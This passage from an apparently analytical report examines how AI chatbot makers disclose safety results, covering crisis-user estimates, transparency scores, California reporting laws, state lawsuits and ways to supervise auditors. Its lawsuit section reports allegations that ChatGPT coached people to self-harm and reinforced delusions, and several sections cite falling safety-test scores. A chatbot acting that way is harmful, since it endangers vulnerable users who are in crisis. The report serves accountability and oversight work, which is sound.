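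The July card also estimates how often replies break the rules in ordinary use, a rate missing from the August card. OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, had Sol rewrite the last reply and labeled the results automatically. It forecast that about 0.02% of replies would break its mental health rules, down from 0.03%. That is still 200,000 replies per billion, before any filters. The sample excluded images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI concedes that the labels may be imprecise for rare events.

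OpenAI corrects its system cards publicly. On September 22, 2026, it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a medical test after discovering a misconfiguration, and recorded the revision in a change log (OpenAI, 2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 17, also has a change log.

### Grok and the transparency index

xAI, the maker of Grok, has published much less. Its card for Grok 4, from August 2025, was short. It covered refusals of harmful requests, deception and sycophancy, but had no section on teenagers or emotional reliance, although xAI had added a flirtatious animated companion to Grok a month earlier.

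The best comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards up to 100 points for disclosures about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

| Companies | Score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | 78 on average |
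| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 36 on average |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI | 15 on average |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

xAI didn't send the researchers a report on its model, Grok 3. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists it among six companies for which the researchers had to compile one themselves. OpenAI did submit a report but still lost 14 points compared with 2024. Neither company earned a single point for basic information about the model itself, such as its size, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

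The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the index added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The researchers also made several of the questions harder. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, which is a clearer sign that openness declined.

The index doesn't measure safety, and its top three companies sell mainly to businesses, so a parent can't use IBM's score of 95 to choose a chatbot for a 14-year-old. A low score does mean that there will be few claims for anyone to check.

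### From a percentage to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
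| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added together.

The reported rate of a problem depends on whether the company counts users or messages. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* gives OpenAI's figures for both. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages, so a company that wanted to make the problem look small would quote messages. The time period matters too. A figure of 1.2 million people a week could mean the same 1.2 million people all year, or as many as 62 million different people over the year.

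The definition also affects the count. OpenAI counted users whose conversations included "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as quoted in EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. A teenager who writes "everyone would be better off without me" might not be included. A definition that included passing thoughts of suicide would give a higher figure.

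Last, the figure depends on the detector, the system that flags the conversations. If it flags 0.15% of 800 million users, it has flagged 1.2 million people, but some of them aren't suicidal and it will have missed others who are. These error rates are invented:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other users it flags by mistake | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mistaken flags | 400,000 | 80,000 |
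| Correct flags | 800,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Share of suicidal users it catches | 80% | 50% |
| True number of suicidal users | 1 million | 2.2 million |

Both detectors would report exactly 0.15%. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, but even a tenth of its estimate would be 120,000 people a week, enough to justify an audit of how ChatGPT treats them.

OpenAI also published test results for the updated model. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of its replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate how many people get a poor reply each week.

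Since then OpenAI has published many more scores, and some have fallen. In the card for the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI reported that the mental health score fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, which means the share of bad replies roughly doubled. For a newer voice model, OpenAI reported 82% on emotional reliance, down from 88% for the voice mode it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, lists a new test called MentalHealthBench.

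All these scores describe the model's replies. Neither GPT-5.6 card has a section on how many users are in crisis, so the October 2025 estimate seems to be the latest. If the share hasn't changed, at least 1.5 million of ChatGPT's billion-plus users now show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

### Reports that governments demand

SB 243, the 2025 California law that defines companion chatbots, requires their operators to report on crisis referrals. The statistics go to the state's Department of Public Health, according to the Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). Starting July 1, 2027, each operator must report yearly how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for users with suicidal thoughts. The department will post the data online.

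The law doesn't require a report to include the chatbot's number of users or the number of conversations that called for a referral. If reports list 50,000 referrals for one app and 5,000 for another, the first may have more users, more users in crisis or better detection, or it may send a hotline number to many people who show no sign of crisis.

SB 53, another California law of 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must cover basics such as intended uses and supported languages. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what they redacted and why. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk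 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One teenager's suicide falls far below that threshold, so SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish any of its scores on under-18s or emotional reliance.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the makers of the companion chatbots Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of self-harm. A company that didn't answer risked fines of up to A$825,000 a day. The FTC used a similar power in 2025 to ask companies, among other things, how they back up their public claims that their chatbots are safe and suitable for minors. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) lists Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and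 OpenAI among the companies it questioned.

Direct questions seem the most useful of these methods, because a regulator can ask about a particular product's weaknesses and the company can't skip the awkward questions. But the answers still come from the company, and the public may never see them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor private disclosure. A regulator should publish at least a summary of the answers and have an auditor check a few of them.

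### When companies decide whether to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 required public audit results long before Adam's Law. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and post a summary of the results. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does.

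For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because some might not use such a tool and others might have decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

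City officials did little to detect noncompliance. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Most rejected applicants don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

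A chatbot company could exploit the same weakness by deciding that its product isn't a "companion" under SB 243 and filing nothing. California could make this harder by publishing a list of the operators it expects to file and requiring any operator that disagrees to explain why publicly.

### The states' lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that ChatGPT has coached people to harm themselves, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according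 to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. News From The States reported that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's words, "Built with safety in mind."

These allegations are untested. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The company would prefer industry-wide rules. Fortune noted that the allegations may all concern events before ChatGPT for Teens launched. The states answered that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

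OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Readers can learn little from this average about the teenagers most at risk. If 5% of them spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent six minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. OpenAI could show whether some teenagers use it this heavily by publishing how many spend more than two hours a day on it.

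### Does liability make reports more truthful?

Neely (2026), a former lawyer, argues in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that either an independent evaluator or a court will eventually test a company's safety claims, and that the evaluator is cheaper. On this view, the threat of a lawsuit should make companies check their claims before publishing them.

The threat can also make companies publish less. A company that writes "alerts reach parents within an hour" can lose a lawsuit over one late alert, whereas a vague claim like "built with safety in mind" is hard to disprove. Reporting failed tests honestly is also risky. Plaintiffs have already cited OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as evidence of inadequate testing, and they would have had less to quote if OpenAI had not published it.

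Research on financial reporting supports both views. Skinner (1994) found that companies often announced bad earnings news early, and argued that they did so partly to avoid being sued for hiding it. But Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies sued by shareholders over their disclosures tended to disclose less afterward. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied technology companies after Congress gave honest forecasts more legal protection in 1995. The companies published more forecasts, and the researchers found no sign that the forecasts became less accurate.

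So far, lawsuits don't seem to have made OpenAI disclose less in its system cards. The company published its first under-18 scores two months after Florida sued it, when it already faced many private suits. But this evidence comes from one company, and the states' suits are too recent to have had much effect.

Liability probably improves reports when the law also specifies what they must contain, because then a company can't protect itself by staying silent. SB 53 does some of this for catastrophic risks by requiring a summary, prohibiting materially false or misleading statements, and protecting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule for consumer products could require test results, sample sizes and incident rates. Without such a rule, more lawsuits will probably lead companies to publish more vague statements like "Built with safety in mind."

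### A checklist for judging a report

1. Does the report cover the product you use, including the version, age mode, language and voice or text?
2. What is each percentage a percentage of: users, conversations or replies?
3. How many cases did the company test, who chose them and who graded the replies?
4. Did the company test the whole product, or only the model without its filters and alerts?
5. Does the report include any failures? If not, the tests were probably too easy or the company left some out.
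6. Do the incident numbers come with a denominator and an explanation of how the company detected the incidents?
7. Which results from the last report are missing from this one?
8. Which claims did an outsider check, and could that outsider publish without the company's permission, as METR can?
9. What did the company withhold, and has anyone independent seen it?
10. Could anyone prove the main safety claim wrong? If not, ignore it.

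## Supervising the auditors

An auditor who breaks the independence rules usually does so in the operator's favor, so the operator has no reason to complain, and parents, who do have a reason, lack the evidence. The rules therefore need an outside enforcer. European platform law leaves part of this job to the audited company, which must check that its own auditor is independent. Gujarat's regulator could take away an auditor's certificate, but before the experiment nobody routinely repeated the auditors' readings, so the regulator couldn't tell which auditors deserved to lose their certificates.

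### Eight tools

| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (the state decides who may practice) | People without the required training, or with a record of misconduct | Qualified people who give false passes |
| Accreditation (a recognized body assesses the audit firm) | Missing expertise, poor procedures, side businesses that create conflicts | Most of what the firm does when the accreditor isn't watching |
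| Inspection of audit files | Skipped tests, and conclusions without enough evidence | Invented evidence that looks complete |
| Back-checks | False results and careless grading | Dangers that the auditor never tested for |
| Surprise visits | Whatever the operator hides before an announced visit | Faults that leave no trace on the day |
| Liability | Failures that hurt someone who can prove it in court | Harm that nobody connects with the audit |
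| Whistleblower protection | Deliberate concealment and pressure from managers | Mistakes that nobody inside has noticed |
| Removal from a register | Nothing by itself, but it stops a known offender | Offenders who return under another firm's name |

Licensing and accreditation come before the audit, so they can't show whether a particular result is true. File inspections and back-checks can, but they find different faults. Suppose an audit file contains 500 graded conversations and two clinicians' signatures. An inspector would see that the work looks complete, while a back-check, in which a second team grades the conversations again, might find that 40 of the passes should have been failures.

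### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, large American accounting firms reviewed one another. About a month after Enron went bankrupt, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. The act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and punishes the auditors of public companies.

The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how the board inspects audit firms. Inspectors examine a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They choose which audits to review, and the firm has no say. They read the auditor's working papers on selected parts of each audit, usually the most difficult, and interview the team. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing. The firm can reply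 before the board decides whether to publish the finding. Criticism of the firm's general quality control stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months.

The list of audits to be inspected has to stay secret too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists through former and current PCAOB staff, and its employees improved some of the files before the inspectors saw them. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case, which also covered cheating on training exams. Inspectors of AI auditors will face the same risk, because they and the auditors will come from the same small group of experts.

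### What the deficiency rates mean

The PCAOB's most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct, but inspectors often can't tell, because they see only the auditor's papers and the company's public statements, not the company's books.

The Big Four in this table are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The figures come from *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025), *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Ho, 2025) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

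| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a deficiency | All inspected audits with a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | – |

Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so a rate of 46% doesn't mean that nearly half of all audits are bad. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 of EY's audits in each of the last two rounds, 48 of them picked for their risks. In 2024 they found deficiencies in 17 of those 48, but in only one of the other 16.

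Most deficiencies do not lead to corrected accounts either. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit firms, counted one correction connected with the 312 audits in the latest reports on the six largest firms. This is some comfort to investors, but an audit has still failed if the auditor lacked the evidence to support its opinion, even if the opinion was right. A chatbot's crisis alerts may work perfectly, but an auditor who passes them without opening the logs has no way of knowing that.

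It is harder to explain why the Big Four's rate more than doubled in two years and then fell by more than two-thirds. EY told Ho and Flook that its own improvement, from 28% to 5% in a single year, was a direct result of investing $1 billion in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the chance that luck explains the four firms' latest improvement at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last, which would fit a dispute over the findings. The post describes this explanation as speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

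The rates probably reflect both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspections. Some improvement looks real, since the rate was already falling under the previous, tougher board. Inspectors are also still finding faults. About a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, were deficient in 2025. But it is hard to believe that four large firms all changed so much in one year. The PCAOB warns against simple comparisons because the mix of audits it inspects differs from year to year and from firm to firm.

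Inspectors picked only 12 of EY's audits at random in 2025 and found no deficiencies in them, which is consistent with a true deficiency rate anywhere from zero to about 22%. A larger random sample would narrow that range. A supervisor of AI auditors should review a random sample of audits every year and have new inspectors regrade a few old files to see whether the grading standard has shifted.

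### Penalties, and the board's position in 2026

The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, which ends its work for public companies. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024. Total penalties for faulty audit work fell by half, to $17.6 million. Nearly one in five firms punished for such work lost their registration, most of them temporarily. The median fine for a firm was $175,000, whereas Enron paid Andersen $52 million in one year. For a large firm, the threat to its registration and reputation must therefore matter more than the fine.

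The board imposed more than 98% of its 2025 penalties before its chair, Erica Williams, left on July 22. It completed only five more cases about audit work that year. Under Williams, it had imposed about three-quarters of all such penalties in its history. The amount of enforcement can therefore vary widely under the same legal powers.

The board depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The CLS post reports that the SEC has since cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members* (2026). There is no evidence that Logothetis influenced EY's results, but the CLS post suggests that Congress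 ask whether officials from the Big Four stayed out of decisions about their former firms.

The PCAOB is still operating. In November 2026 it approved a plan through 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It has also divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

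### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier authorized by a member state. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. In 2004 TÜV also approved the implants' design, which specified a medical gel from the supplier Nusil.

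From October 2002, PIP used an unapproved gel in many of its breast implants. TÜV's job was to examine the design file and periodically inspect whether PIP followed its approved procedures. The law allowed surprise visits but didn't generally require them, and TÜV announced its visits. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that this gave staff time to hide the containers of unapproved gel and the paperwork for it. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about its supposed use of the approved gel.

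But PIP's purchase records showed that the company bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. TÜV argued in court that comparing purchases with production was harder than it sounds, since PIP bought many materials for many products and could have been using up old stock. That might excuse the auditors for missing a dip in purchases, but they should have asked about a year with none.

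The fraud came out after surgeons reported that PIP's implants were rupturing and the French medical safety agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the other gel. TÜV then suspended its certificates. By late 2013 more than 16,000 women had had the implants removed, Medical Xpress (2013) reported, although health officials in several countries did not consider them toxic. Mas was sentenced to four years in prison. Several employees must have helped to hide the gel, so a safe way for them to report it might have ended the fraud years earlier.

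Courts disagreed about TÜV's share of the blame:

- In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV liable, but an appeal court reversed the decision.
- In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. If there is evidence that a device may break the rules, however, the certifier must take all necessary steps (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*).
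- In early 2021 the appeal court in Versailles cleared TÜV, while the one in Aix-en-Provence held it liable and accepted claims from 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d’Aix-en-Provence, 2021, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*).
- In May 2021 the Cour d’appel de Paris (2021) also held two TÜV companies liable, and awarded patients provisional sums of €3,000 or €6,000.
- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. But it overturned part of the Aix ruling, which had dated TÜV's liability from 2001, before the fraud began. The auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004, so the case went to another appeal court.

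TÜV won every case in Germany, where TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 decisions dismissing claims. The French criminal courts also treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. Thirteen years after the fraud came out, French courts were still deciding when TÜV's responsibility began. Liability is therefore a slow and uncertain way to supervise an auditor.

Legislators acted faster. In September 2013 the European Commission told certifiers to make unannounced inspections and check samples, as CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains. The Medical Devices Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, certifiers must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material purchased matches the number of devices made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

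A chatbot auditor can make similar comparisons. If the operator claims to have sent parents 12,000 text alerts last year, its phone company should have billed it for about 12,000 messages.

### A back-check of 50 cases

Suppose an auditor reports the results of 1,000 test conversations, and a second party chosen by the supervisor checks a random sample of 50. If a share *f* of the results is false, the chance that the sample contains at least one false result is about 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰.

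| False results among the 1,000 | Chance that the 50 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | above 99% |
| 50 (5%) | about 92% |
| 20 (2%) | about 64% |
| 10 (1%) | about 40% |

This check will almost certainly expose an auditor who makes up results wholesale, but a false pass may need only a few changes. If a chatbot really passed 930 of the 1,000 cases and the pass mark is 95%, the auditor has to alter only 20 results, and would escape the check about a third of the time.

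The second party can improve its chances of finding false results by choosing which cases to check. Suppose all 20 false results are among the 200 conversations about suicide, where failures would hurt the operator most. If the second party draws its 50 cases from those 200, its chance of finding at least one false result rises from 64% to over 99%. It still needs to check a few random cases from the rest, or auditors will learn which results nobody checks.

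A second party that reruns an audit may not be able to tell whether the auditor's result was false, because chatbots vary their answers. It may get a bad reply to the same messages that got the auditor a good one. Operators also update their products, so a rerun in June may test a different chatbot from the one the auditor tested in March.

Regrading saved transcripts avoids most of this problem. On the day of the test, the auditor can give the supervisor a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits them later. The second party should also compare the transcripts with the operator's server logs to check whether the auditor invented a conversation, or ran 1,300 and reported only the best 1,000.

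To check whether the auditor's results are typical of the product, the second party needs a frozen version, which is a preserved copy of the model with its instructions, filters and settings. Replies will still vary between runs, so the second party should compare failure rates instead of single answers. If the auditor reported that 5% of cases failed and 8 of 50 (16%) fail in the rerun, the probability of a gap that large by chance alone is below 1%. The operator should keep the frozen version until the back-check is over. A company that rents its model needs the supplier to agree to this, since the supplier may otherwise withdraw the model before the back-check ends.

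### Who could inspect AI auditors

No regulator seems to have the job of routinely inspecting AI auditors' files. The PCAOB can't do it under its present powers, which cover audits of public companies and securities brokers. The California Board of Accountancy can investigate accountants, but many AI auditors aren't accountants.

The Government Operations Agency is the obvious candidate to supervise auditors in California. SB 813, as published on GovBuddy, directs the agency to consider poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a designated verification organization. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 explicitly requires the agency to inspect an auditor's files without a complaint, and few people will have both a reason to complain and the evidence.

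Accreditation is more developed. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on an older standard that restricts certifiers' consulting for their clients. National accreditation bodies can assess a certifier against these standards, partly by watching its auditors at work. This would help exclude incompetent certifiers. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether its chatbot gives a suicidal teenager a crisis line, and PIP's certified quality system did not prevent it from selling substandard breast implants.

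Full inspections need staff who could carry out the audits themselves, so the shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle. Back-checks need far fewer such people. If two clinicians each reviewed 50 transcripts from every audit, at ten minutes per transcript, 30 audits a year would take 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. Gujarat found its back-checkers at engineering colleges, and a supervisor of AI auditors could similarly hire clinicians and computer scientists from universities, provided they don't work for the operators. Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could handle the cases that need more technical skill.

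### Can a weak register do harm?

AB 1405 requires registered auditors to display their registration number in all advertising for their audits, according to the digest on CalMatters. A parent who sees "California registered AI auditor no. 27" may wrongly assume that the state has tested the auditor's competence, since few parents are likely to read the agency's notice that a listing is not an endorsement. A weak register could then be worse than none, because a careless firm would look as trustworthy as a rigorous one and could charge less.

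Supporters of a state list of auditors argue that without one, the state can't collect complaints about auditors or remove the bad ones. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a "first step" toward a system with more required audits.

This reply is convincing only if somebody checks the auditors' work, because the threat of removal alone didn't prevent false passes in Gujarat. California could start by having a second team recheck a few randomly chosen audits each year and publishing the results beside each auditor's name. Parents and operators could then see how often the second team agreed with each auditor.
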